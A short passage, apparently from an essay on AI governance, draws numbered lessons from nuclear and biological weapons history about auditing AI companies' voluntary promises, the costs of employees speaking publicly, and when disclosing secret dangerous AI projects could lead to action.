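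6. Check what happens after the government agrees (strong). Chiang's agreement with Wu did not stop Taiwan's bomb programme, and the Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet germ programme. Voluntary promises by AI companies need outside auditors who can see what the companies do afterwards.

7. Weigh what speaking publicly will cost (weak). The end of PSAC suggests that an insider who speaks out may close the channel for others, but the scientists' open campaign of 1945 over atomic research succeeded. Which of these is closer to the position of an AI company employee depends on whether anyone inside is still listening.

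8. Disclose secret violations only where someone can act on them (weak). Chang could count on American power over Taiwan, while Vanunu had no such help. An employee who reports a dangerous AI project would need a regulator or foreign government with comparable power over the developer, and for the largest companies in the United States and China there may be none outside their own governments.
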